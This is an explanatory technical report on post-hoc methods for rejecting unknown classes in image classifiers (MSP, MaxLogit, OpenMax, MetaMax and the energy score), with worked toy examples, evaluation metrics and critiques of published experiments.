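# Rejecting unseen classes with simple functions of a classifier's activations

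## Why a classifier gives a known label to an unknown input

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a list fixed before training. Training adjusts the classifier using labelled examples of every class on the list. A classifier trained on cats, dogs, horses and frogs returns one of those four labels for any picture, even one of a zebra or a screen of static. The classes on the list are the known classes, and a class that appears only after training, such as zebras, is an unknown class.

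In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tested AlexNet, a widely used image network with 1,000 known classes, on photographs from categories outside its training set. It labeled a picture of rocks as a baseball and an unfamiliar fish as a hammerhead shark.

Nobody can collect training examples of everything outside the known classes, so many researchers leave the trained network unchanged and compute a score from its activations. The score should be high for known inputs and low for unknown ones. The simplest scores take the maximum activation or add up the activations' exponentials or cubes. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax and several later methods first fit a statistical distribution to the activations that training images produce. Both approaches rely on the last few steps of the network.

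### From features to softmax

Most of a network's layers turn pixels into a list of numbers called features. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes using 1,024 features. The last layer, which is linear, has one row of weights per known class. For each class, it multiplies each feature by the matching weight in the row and adds up the products to get the class's logit.

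Suppose a toy layer has two features and four classes, with weight rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). An image with features (2, 1) then has logits 3, 1, −1 and −3.

Softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ known classes into numbers that look like probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

For the toy image the four exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 0.37 and 0.05, which add up to 23.22. Dividing each by the total gives 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002.

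Softmax has no output for "none of these". Its denominator includes only the known classes, so the outputs add up to 1 for every input, and the largest of four outputs is always at least 0.25. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit of the toy image gives −7, −9, −11 and −13, but the output for the first class is still 0.865. An input with low logits throughout can therefore get exactly the same output as one with high logits throughout.

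Dhamija and colleagues trace this complaint to early work by Ofer Matan and colleagues, who added a constant term $e^{\alpha}$ to the denominator to represent "none of the above". Matan's group trained its network with that term, but arithmetic is enough to show the effect. With α = 5, the toy image's top output drops from 0.865 to 0.117, while the top output for an input with logits 8, 1, −4 and −5 falls only from 0.999 to 0.952.

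The problem gets worse as an input moves further from the boundary between classes, because the classifier becomes more confident in its label. Doubling the toy image's features also doubles its logits, which raises the top output to 0.982, and tripling the features raises it to 0.998. These changes move the input further out in the same direction, perhaps far beyond any training image. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes this behaviour in standard softmax networks.

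A classifier sometimes spreads its probability thinly over the known classes when given an unknown input, but it can also give one class a high probability. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits and ran it on characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. It gave most of the characters a high softmax output for some digit. With a softmax cut-off that let through only 1% of the Devanagari characters, the network accepted and correctly named fewer than 8% of the digits. Loosening the cut-off to let through 10% of the characters raised that figure to 90%.

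### Two layers with one name

Papers in this field often describe a method as working on the "penultimate layer", which can mean either the logits or the features. Bendale and Boult count softmax as the last layer, so their penultimate layer is AlexNet's last fully connected layer, which outputs the logits, one value per class. Most later authors, including Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2022) in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, count the linear layer as the last one and mean the features that feed into it. This difference also affects experiments. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, apply OpenMax to the features, although Bendale and Boult built it on the logits.

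"Sum the exponentials of the penultimate layer" therefore describes two different scores. For the toy image, the sum over the logits is 23.22, which is the softmax denominator, and the sum over the features, 2 and 1, is 10.11. If the features are swapped to (1, 2), the logits become 3, 2, 1 and −3. The sum over the logits rises to 30.24, while the sum over the features stays at 10.11. The sum over the features does not involve the weights that connect features to classes, so there is no reason to expect the two scores to rank inputs the same way.

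### Scores, thresholds and tasks

A post-hoc score is a number computed from the features, logits or softmax outputs of a trained network. In this report, a larger score always means that the input is more likely to belong to a known class. The operator picks a threshold θ. If the score is at least θ, the system returns the network's predicted class. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

Van den Bergh and colleagues point out that most post-hoc scores only decide whether to accept the predicted class and do not change it. These scores also cannot change the network's features, so if a known and an unknown class have the same features, no function of those features can separate them. This may be partly why more accurate classifiers tend to be better at rejection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and success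 at detecting unknown ones, across three methods and the field's usual small datasets.

Open-set recognition is the task of correctly classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting inputs from unknown classes. In Vaze and colleagues' formal version, the system returns a distribution over the known classes for each input, assuming the input belongs to one of them, and a score for whether it belongs to any of them.

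Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader than open-set recognition because it covers any input unlike the training data. Researchers usually score it as a yes-or-no decision, regardless of whether the classifier's label was right. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) distinguish semantic shift, a change in what the picture shows, such as a zebra in place of a horse, from covariate shift, a change in how it looks, such as a charcoal drawing of a horse. An open-set recogniser should reject the zebra and still label the drawing a horse, while an OOD detector may flag both as unusual.

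In a typical OOD test, the classifier is trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the unknown inputs come from other datasets, such as street-view house numbers or textures. In a typical open-set test, it is trained on six of the ten classes and the other four serve as unknowns, so all the pictures come from the same source. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard the two fields as close in method and different mainly in testing protocol. Most post-hoc scores can be used in both.

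Classification with a reject option is an older idea that is easy to confuse with open-set recognition. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, describe it as rejecting inputs that lie between two known classes, where a wrong label is likely. This method can reject an ambiguous input that belongs to a known class, and it can accept an input that belongs to no known class but lies far from every boundary, where a classifier's confidence is highest.

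### How to measure a score

Take four known inputs with scores 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four unknown inputs with scores 5, 3, 2 and 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Here the known input scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less informative about any particular deployment.

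FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. With only four known inputs, the system must accept all four, so the threshold drops to a score of 4 and the system also accepts one in four unknown inputs, giving an FPR95 of 25%. FPR95 is sensitive to known inputs with unusually low scores. If the weakest known input had scored 0, the threshold would have dropped to 0 and the system would have accepted every unknown input. FPR95 would have risen to 100%, while the AUROC would have fallen only to 0.75.

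Some papers, including work by Hendrycks and colleagues, treat the anomaly rather than the ordinary input as the positive case, so a high score means "unknown". Reversing both the roles and the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged. It changes FPR95, which then measures the share of ordinary inputs the system flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies.

Neither measure takes any account of whether accepted inputs get the right label, an objection that *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) raises against AUROC. Dhamija and colleagues had already adapted a curve from face recognition to deal with it. For each threshold they plot two quantities:

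- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly
- the false positive rate, which is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts

The area under this curve is the AUOSCR. Suppose the classifier mislabels the known input with score 6. None of that input's four pairs then counts, so the area falls from 15/16 to 11/16, or 0.69. Even a score that perfectly separated known from unknown inputs could not raise the AUOSCR above 0.75, because the classifier labels only three of the four known inputs correctly.

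Van den Bergh and colleagues tested networks on splits of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that range from easy to hard according to how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. With ordinary training and the largest softmax output as the score, AUROC fell from 95.3% on the easiest split to 86.4% on the hardest. AUOSCR, which cannot exceed accuracy on the known classes, rose from 75.6% to 78.1% because that accuracy was higher on the hardest split (85.7%) than on the easiest (77.4%).

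Softmax outputs also have a rounding problem. When one logit exceeds the others by about 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds the top output to exactly 1. No threshold can separate inputs tied at 1, so the curve stops before it reaches low false positive rates. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) does not compute the area under the curve for this reason.

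### The two simplest scores

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest softmax output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. MaxLogit, which Vaze and colleagues call the maximum logit score, is the largest logit before softmax. Neither score has parameters to fit or tune except the threshold.

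Three logit vectors show how they differ. A comes from a clear example of a known class, B from the toy image above, which produces a weak response, and C from an input that resembles two known classes equally.

| Vector | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 1, −4, −5) | 0.999 | 8 |
| B | (3, 1, −1, −3) | 0.865 | 3 |
| C | (5, 5, −5, −5) | 0.500 | 5 |

Both scores rank A highest, but they rank B and C in opposite orders. A threshold of 0.8 on MSP accepts B and rejects C, while a threshold of 4 on MaxLogit rejects B and accepts C. C's top logit is larger than B's, but two classes share it, so softmax splits the probability evenly between them.

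The correct order depends on what C is. If C is a photograph of a known shark species that looks much like another known species, MaxLogit correctly ranks it above B. If C shows a third species that the network never trained on, MSP correctly ranks it low, but it would rank the known shark just as low. The logits are the same in both cases, so no function of them can distinguish the two.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the first case becomes common as the list of known classes grows, because a list of thousands contains many near-duplicates, which give ordinary known images low MSPs. They tested this with three networks trained on a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K, which has thousands of classes, and used photographs of species outside that dataset as the unknown inputs. For the first network, the average AUROC was 54.6% with MSP and 63.2% with MaxLogit, and the other two showed similar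 gains. MaxLogit did better in 28 of the 30 combinations of network and species group, and both exceptions involved mammals. These results support the argument, though an AUROC of 63% is still poor. On unknown amphibians, the first network's AUROC with MSP was about 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

MSP does better on small problems, where its main defect is that its scores look like probabilities but aren't reliable as probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average top output of 91%, which is far too high a confidence for inputs that contain no digit. Real digits still tended to score higher, and the AUROC was 90%. A score can therefore rank inputs well without being a usable probability. For that it would have to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

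Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes MaxLogit by that constant but leaves softmax unchanged. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so training does not directly raise the overall level of the logits for known inputs. Experiments on trained networks show that this level still carries useful information, but the loss does not guarantee this.

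## OpenMax: fitting the tail of distances to each class

MaxLogit uses only the largest logit, and MSP uses the others only through a sum. OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's replacement for softmax, uses the pattern of all the logits. For example, a photograph of a great white shark produces a high logit for its own class, fairly high ones for other sharks and whales, and very low ones for birds and baseballs. Bendale and Boult hypothesize that most known classes have a fairly stable pattern of this kind. If the network labels an input "great white shark" but the remaining logits don't fit the pattern, the label is suspect.

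OpenMax measures the misfit as a distance and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, using a curve fitted to training images. It then uses that number to move part of the leading logits to an extra output for "unknown". It doesn't change the network's weights.

### Fitting a curve for each class

The fitting algorithm runs once, after training. For each known class $c$ it has four steps:

1. Collect the logits of every training image of class $c$ that the network labels correctly.
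2. Average them to get the class's mean activation vector, $\mu_c$.
3. Measure the distance from each of these images' logits to $\mu_c$.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The number of distances in the fit is the tail size.

The example class in Bendale and Boult's published code, a fish called the tench, has 1,300 training images. AlexNet labels 1,224 of them correctly, and the fit uses the 20 that lie furthest from the mean. The software library libMR does the fitting and returns three numbers per class: a shift $\tau_c$, a scale $\lambda_c$ and a shape $\kappa_c$. For an input at distance $d$ from the mean, the fitted curve gives

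$$F_c(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}}$$

when $d$ is larger than $\tau_c$, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the mean activation vector for the first class in the toy network is A, (8, 1, −4, −5). Vector B, (3, 1, −1, −3), differs from it by 5, 0, 3 and 2, so the Euclidean distance is √38, or 6.16. With invented parameters (shift 3, scale 2.5 and shape 2), $F$ is 0.80.

The tench fit uses only the 20 largest of 1,224 distances, so $F$ stays near 0 for the other 98% of the images. An $F$ of 0.80 means that about four of the 20 tail images, or 0.3% of all the correctly labelled images, lie further out than the input. It does not mean that the input has an 80% chance of being unknown, because the fit uses no unknown images.

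Bendale and Boult considered a simpler rule with one maximum distance for all classes. They rejected it because the logits of some classes spread out more than those of others, and fitting a curve to each class puts the distances on a common scale.

### What extreme value theory supports

The choice of a Weibull curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of $n$ independent draws from one distribution. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) gives a compact statement of it. Suppose that as $n$ grows, the maximum settles into a limiting distribution after suitable shifting and rescaling, and that this limit is not a single point. The limit must then have the form

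$$G(z) = e^{-\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{z-m}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}}$$

whatever distribution the draws came from. A positive $\xi$ gives the Fréchet type, a negative one gives the Weibull type, and the limit as $\xi$ approaches zero gives the Gumbel type. The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages.

The OpenMax fit only loosely meets these conditions. The theorem describes the maximum of a large sample, but each class supplies only one sample, and so one maximum. Bendale and Boult instead fit the 20 largest values in that sample. A companion theorem covers values above a high cut-off, but it leads to the generalised Pareto distribution, which *C2AE* (2019) uses for its scores.

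Bendale and Boult also take the Weibull type from earlier work on recognition scores instead of estimating $\xi$. For maxima, that type arises when the quantity has a finite upper limit, but Euclidean distances between logits have no obvious upper limit. The Weibull type for maxima is the mirror image of the curve in the previous subsection, which has a lower limit $\tau_c$ and no upper limit.

All the draws must also come from one distribution, so $F$ is meaningful at test time only if new images of a known class follow the same distribution as the training images, and they may not. AlexNet labels 94% of the tench training images correctly but only about 57% of new images across all classes. Tench may be an easy class, but new images probably lie further from the means than training images do.

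*Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) measures the distances from a new input to the training points. If the input lies where known data can occur, the smallest possible distance is zero, and the theory then determines the shape of the tail. The reciprocal of the distance has a limiting distribution with $\xi = 1/p$, where $p$ is the number of dimensions. No comparable result determines the shape for distances to a class mean, which OpenMax uses. The Weibull curve in OpenMax is therefore better seen as a flexible way to rescale distances, and its use needs support from experiments.

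### Revising the logits

The scoring algorithm takes the logits of a new input and ranks the classes from the largest logit down. It revises only the top $\alpha$ classes, because Bendale and Boult expect the distance to be informative only for classes near the top. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the constant in Matan's denominator.) The class at rank $r$ keeps a share of its logit equal to

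$$\omega_c = 1 - \frac{\alpha - r}{\alpha}\,F_c(d_c)$$

where $d_c$ is the distance from the input's logits to $\mu_c$. All classes below the top $\alpha$ have $\omega_c = 1$. The revised logits and the pseudo-activation for "unknown" are

$$\hat z_c = \omega_c z_c, \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_c (1-\omega_c)\,z_c$$

so the total over all outputs stays the same. OpenMax applies softmax to these $K+1$ numbers. The system returns "unknown" if output 0 is the largest, or if the largest output is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.

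In both the preprint and the published version, the line for $\omega_c$ has the exponential term $e^{-(\cdot)}$ where the formula above has $F_c$. This must be a mistake, because the accompanying text specifies the cumulative probability, which rises with distance. The exponential term falls with distance, so the printed line would reduce activations most for inputs close to the mean.

For vector B, let $\alpha$ be 4 and let the four Weibull probabilities be 0.80 (from the calculation above), 0.90, 1.00 and 1.00. The last three are invented.

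| Class | Logit | $F$ | Rank weight | Share kept | Revised logit | Moved to "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | −3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 0 |

The pseudo-activation is 1.80 + 0.45 − 0.25 = 2.00. Softmax over the five numbers gives "unknown" a probability of 0.570, so OpenMax rejects the image. The first class gets 0.256, down from 0.865 under plain softmax.

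The class at rank $\alpha$ always has a rank weight of zero, so the algorithm revises only $\alpha - 1$ classes. With $\alpha = 1$ it changes nothing, and with $\alpha = 2$ it can move at most half of a positive top logit to "unknown", which can then at best tie with the leading class.

Larger logits don't always make OpenMax more likely to accept an input. Doubling the toy image's features gives logits of 6, 2, −2 and −6, which lie 3.16 from the first class's mean. $F$ for that class drops to 0.004, and with the other three probabilities unchanged, OpenMax accepts the image with probability 0.99. Multiplying the original features by ten gives logits of 30, 10, −10 and −30, which lie 35 from the mean, where $F$ is effectively 1. The pseudo-activation is then 25, compared with 7.5 for the first class, and OpenMax rejects the image with near certainty. Plain softmax would give the first class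 an output of almost exactly 1.

### Negative logits and the limits of the guarantee

Bendale and Boult's formal aim was to reject inputs far from the training data. They call the danger of giving such an input a known label "open space risk", and they offer a proof that thresholding OpenMax's unknown output limits this risk, with distance measured between logits. The proof relies on the unknown output rising as the distances grow.

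That holds when the revised logits are positive but fails when they are negative, as the third row of the table shows. The input is far from class 3, so OpenMax keeps only 75% of that class's logit. This raises the logit from −1 to −0.75, which makes class 3 more likely even though the input is far from it. The revision also subtracts 0.25 from the logit for "unknown". Without this revision, the output for "unknown" would have been 0.634 instead of 0.570.

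The effect can reverse the decision. Subtracting 10 from each of B's logits gives −7, −9, −11 and −13, and plain softmax still gives the first class 0.865. With the same Weibull probabilities as before, the revised logits are −2.80, −4.95, −8.25 and −13, and the pseudo-activation is −11. OpenMax now gives "unknown" 0.0002 and the first class 0.892, which is higher than the softmax value, even though the four curves mark the input as an outlier for every class. Lowering all the logits further pushes the output for the first class towards 1, however far the input is from every mean, so the guarantee does not cover such inputs.

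How often this matters depends on the network. When OpenMax revises the top ten of AlexNet's 1,000 logits, those ten are probably positive for most images. A network with six classes has few runners-up, and some of their logits are likely to be negative. Training does not prevent the problem, because the usual loss does not fix the overall level of the logits.

### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a pre-trained AlexNet with 80,000 images:

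- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes
- 15,000 images of unknown classes, from about 360 categories that the 2010 edition of the ImageNet contest included and the 2012 edition dropped
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class

Anh Nguyen and colleagues made the fooling images by adjusting pixels until a network assigned them to a chosen class with near certainty. Most of the images are unrecognizable to people. AlexNet processes ten crops of each image, so Bendale and Boult fitted separate means and curves for each crop and averaged the ten sets of outputs.

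They scored the methods by F-measure, $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ counts known images with the right label, $FP$ counts known images that the system got wrong, and $FN$ counts unknown and fooling images that it accepted as known. OpenMax reached 0.595. For comparison, they trained a 1-vs-set machine on the same logits. This linear classifier, which confines each class to a slab between two planes, reached 0.407.

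OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly (12.3% of the test set) than the plain network, which rejects nothing, and 3,450 more (4.3%) than softmax with its best threshold. Thresholding softmax therefore gives 6,397 of the 9,847, or about two-thirds of the improvement. The F-measure curves of the two thresholded methods lie close together, on an axis that runs only from 0.56 to 0.60.

Much of OpenMax's advantage comes from the fooling images. Bendale and Boult's illustrations give the outputs for the class that each picture was labelled with:

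| Labelled class | Picture | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | real baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Baseball | fooling image | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Baseball | rocks (unknown class) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Hammerhead | real hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Hammerhead | fooling image | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Hammerhead | another fish (unknown class) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A fooling image raises one logit without raising those of related classes, so its logits end up far from the class mean, which OpenMax is well suited to detect. Softmax was already unsure about the two pictures of unknown classes, and OpenMax lowered the output for one and slightly raised it for the other. Fooling images make up half of the test's non-known images, far more than most deployed classifiers would encounter, so the overall F-measure overstates how well OpenMax would work in ordinary use.

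Unknown classes that resemble known ones are hard for OpenMax to reject. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, softmax labels a subway train, an unknown class, as a streetcar with probability 0.52, and OpenMax gives the same label with probability 0.64. They concede that OpenMax will usually accept an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one, because its logits follow nearly the same pattern. This is one reason they kept the threshold $\varepsilon$ as a second way to reject.

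OpenMax also makes new mistakes on images of known classes. It rejected an image of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax had classified correctly with probability 0.9991. It also relabelled a police van as an ambulance. This second error can happen because partly rejecting the top class can lower its score below another class's. Of the five post-hoc methods that van den Bergh and colleagues tested, only OpenMax can change the predicted class in this way.

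The gain was measured with one network on one test set, so it is unclear how well it generalizes. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a later method for open-set recognition, states that OpenMax never did much better than a good ordinary classifier.

### Settings chosen with sample unknowns

OpenMax requires choosing a tail size, a value of $\alpha$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$. Bendale and Boult propose trying combinations on training images plus a sample of images from outside the known classes, and keeping the combination with the highest F-measure. Such samples are known unknowns, so this procedure uses information about unknown classes that a purely post-hoc method is not supposed to need. If the sample differs from the images the system receives later, the settings may not suit those images.

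They answer that the search only sets the overall sensitivity, since no experiment can cover every possible unknown class. They did not use fooling images to choose the threshold, yet OpenMax rejected those images best. This is fair evidence against overfitting to the sample, though it comes from the images on which OpenMax has its clearest advantage.

Bendale and Boult tried tail sizes of 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50, and F-measure was highest at 20. A larger tail begins closer to the class mean, so $F$ starts to rise at smaller distances. For the tench, a tail of 20 covers 1.6% of the correctly labelled images and a tail of 50 covers 4.1%. With larger tails, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but also more known ones. In *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (2021), which applies a similar Weibull fit to radio transmitters, raising the tail size from 10 to 60 left accuracy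 on an unseen class unchanged and lowered accuracy on known classes from 94.74% to 93.89%.

No general rule determines where a tail begins, and *C2AE* treats this as the main difficulty in modelling tails. Using a fixed count makes it harder to reuse settings on another dataset. The documentation of pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors, includes an example that runs OpenMax on CIFAR-10 with a tail size of 25. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so that tail covers at most about 0.5% of them if the network labels nearly all correctly. The original experiment used almost the same count, but its tail was about three times as large relative to the class.

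Bendale and Boult found that $\alpha = 10$ worked best, with lower F-measures for smaller values and almost no gain for larger ones. They suggest that lower-ranked logits are too small to matter. Another possible explanation is that, through the rank weights, $\alpha$ also limits how much of the top logit can move to "unknown", to 80% at $\alpha = 5$, 90% at $\alpha = 10$ and 95% at $\alpha = 20$.

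The choice of distance made little difference on ImageNet, where a weighted combination of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, did slightly better than either alone. The choice mattered more on other data. On radio transmitters from three unseen classes, accuracy was 89.2% with Euclidean distance, 44.4% with cosine distance and 93.4% with the two combined. Hassen (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, also found the combination much better than Euclidean distance on malware and handwritten digits.

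### One mean per class and a distance outside training

A single mean describes a class well only if the logits of its images form one cluster. Suppose half the images of a class show the object indoors and half outdoors, and the runner-up classes differ between the two settings. The mean then lies between the two groups, where there may be few, if any, real images. An unknown input that lands there looks typical of the class, while ordinary members look like outliers.

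Bendale and Boult acknowledge this and reply that logits should vary much less than pixels. A shark seen from the side and one seen with its jaws open look very different, but each view resembles the same view of other sharks, so the logits of related classes should stay in similar proportions. They are less sure about context. A baseball on a desk may activate different related classes from a baseball in a pitcher's hand. They suggest using several means per class as future work. *Various Algorithms & Software Tools (VAST)*, a code collection from Boult's VAST Lab, later included a "Multimodal OpenMax".

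Hassen raises a more basic objection, that the usual training loss rewards the network for ranking the right class first and does not directly pull images of a class towards their mean. The loss also does not use the distance that OpenMax relies on at test time, so that distance may be wrong for the space the network has learned.

Hassen's remedy is to include the distance in the training loss. This loss, called ii-loss, is the average squared distance of training samples from their class mean, minus the squared distance between the two closest class means. Minimising it makes classes compact and keeps them apart. At test time the system rejects an input if its distance to the nearest mean exceeds a threshold, which is set so that 99% of training samples fall within it. One threshold for all classes worked better than one per class, which suggests that training can replace the separate Weibull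 curves that OpenMax fits to each class.

Hassen compared the methods on digits and two malware datasets, with six known classes and 30 runs for each dataset. The networks trained with ii-loss had significantly higher F-scores than OpenMax on all three. OpenMax was weakest on Android malware, where several classes had fewer than 60 samples. Test samples from small classes fell far from their class means, so OpenMax labelled them unknown. This is consistent with how OpenMax fits the tail. A class with 50 samples leaves about 37 for training in Hassen's split, so a tail of 20 would include more than half of them.

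The experiment changes both the network and the rejection rule, so it does not isolate the effect of the Weibull fit. It also loses the main convenience of OpenMax, which is being able to use a network that someone else has already trained.

### MetaMax: a fit without means or distances

*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) keeps the network and the Weibull curve but drops the means and distances. For each class, it takes the logits of every training image of that class and removes the class's own logit. The remaining logits are the non-match scores, which show how strongly the images activate the other classes. *MetaMax* pools these scores over all the images and fits a Weibull curve to the largest $q$.

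Part of the motivation for MetaMax is that it has more data to fit, since it gets $K-1$ non-match scores from each training image, while OpenMax gets one distance. The gain is smaller than a factor of $K-1$, because the scores from one image are related to each other and the fit uses only the largest few. Lyu and colleagues also plotted images of one house-number digit and found that those with a higher logit for another digit tended to lie further from their own class mean, so non-match scores can partly stand in for distances.

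The scoring step resembles OpenMax's, except that it leaves the top logit unchanged and moves part of the runner-up logits to "unknown". It also has no threshold $\varepsilon$. As a result, it cannot reject vector B. The only positive runner-up logit is 1, so the pseudo-activation cannot exceed 1, while the first class keeps its full logit of 3. Oddly, for a runner-up class, the published algorithm uses the curve fitted on images of that class, although that fit excludes the logit to which the algorithm applies the curve.

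MetaMax nevertheless did better than OpenMax in every comparison that Lyu and colleagues report. They used four image collections, with six known and four unknown classes in three of them and 20 known classes in the fourth, Tiny ImageNet. The F1 scores, another name for F-measure, were as follows for a DenseNet, a common type of image network:

| Image collection | Softmax | OpenMax | MetaMax |
|---|---|---|---|
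| Digits (MNIST) | 0.644 | 0.758 | 0.813 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.682 | 0.815 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.547 | 0.669 | 0.711 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.512 | 0.627 | 0.683 |

Across this network and two others, MetaMax gained between 0.024 and 0.066 over OpenMax. The softmax baseline is weak, since its curve for detecting unknown images follows the line of random guessing, so it apparently used no threshold on the softmax output. Lyu and colleagues also report an AUROC of 93.8% for MetaMax on CIFAR-10, but their AUROC comparison omits MSP and MaxLogit. The results support the claim that MetaMax improves on OpenMax, but they don't show whether either one beats a score that needs no fitting.

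The tail size $q$ barely affects MetaMax's performance. As $q$ went from 2 to 30 on CIFAR-10, F1 stayed between 0.7109 and 0.7114, and AUROC changed only in the fourth decimal place. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. It could also mean that the exact shape of the fitted tail contributes little, since two data points can hardly determine a Weibull curve precisely.

### Later versions with cosine distance on features

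Researchers who run OpenMax today may be running a different method from the original. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* uses the VAST code, which computes means and distances from the features $\varphi$ and not from the logits. The distance is

$$d = m\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\varphi, \mu_c)\bigr)$$

with an adjustable multiplier $m$. The multiplier allows a more compact model of each class: a value below 1, applied to the training distances alone, would make new inputs look more unusual by comparison. The rest of the procedure follows the original, so the curves come from the features but still revise the logits.

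Cosine distance ignores length. If a class has mean features (4, 2), then (2, 1), (20, 10) and (0.2, 0.1) all have distance 0 from the mean because they point in the same direction. The toy network turns (20, 10) into logits of 30, 10, −10 and −30. With $F = 0$ for the first class, OpenMax does not reduce the logit of 30 and accepts the input with near certainty, although the Euclidean version above rejected the same logits. The short vector (0.2, 0.1) also passes the distance test. Its largest output is about 0.26, so only $\varepsilon$ can reject it.

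Bendale and Boult had warned that cosine distance does not bound the region that OpenMax accepts, because a point can lie at a small angle from the mean and still be far away. The later versions therefore lose the formal property that motivated the original. They also discard the length of the feature vector, which is potentially useful evidence because unknown inputs tend to have shorter vectors than known ones. PostMax, a later fitted-tail method, brings that length back into the score.

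## Summing exponentials of the logits: the energy score

OpenMax has to process the training images before it can score anything. The energy score needs only the logits of the input itself, and softmax already does most of the work. Its denominator is the sum of the exponentials, and dividing by that sum discards its size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed keeping it and using its natural logarithm as a score:

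$$s = \log\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The name comes from physics, where minus the logarithm of such a sum is a free energy. Liu and colleagues define energy with this minus sign, so unknown inputs should have high energy, and they threshold the negative energy. Here "energy score" means $s$, which should be larger for known inputs.

| Vector | Logits | Sum of exponentials | Energy score | MaxLogit | MSP |
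|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 1, −4, −5) | 2,983.70 | 8.00 | 8 | 0.999 |
| B | (3, 1, −1, −3) | 23.22 | 3.15 | 3 | 0.865 |
| C | (5, 5, −5, −5) | 296.84 | 5.69 | 5 | 0.500 |

Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax output shows how the last three columns are related:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \text{MaxLogit} - s$$

The energy score is therefore MaxLogit plus a bonus of −log MSP, which grows as the network's confidence in its label falls. The bonus is 0.15 for B and 0.69 for C. Two classes share C's top logit, which ranks C last under MSP but raises its energy score.

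Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue against MSP. Known inputs tend to have both a high MaxLogit and a high energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph (known) and a house number (unknown) have nearly equal softmax outputs, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

### How far the energy score can differ from MaxLogit

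Let $m$ be the largest logit. The sum contains $e^m$ and some other positive terms, so it is larger than $e^m$. None of the $K$ terms exceeds $e^m$, so the sum is at most $Ke^m$. Taking logarithms gives

$$m < s \le m + \log K$$

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) use these bounds in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* to explain why the two scores behave so similarly. The gap between the scores is at most log K, which is 1.39 with four classes and 6.91 with 1,000. If the MaxLogits of two inputs differ by more than log K, both scores rank them in the same order.

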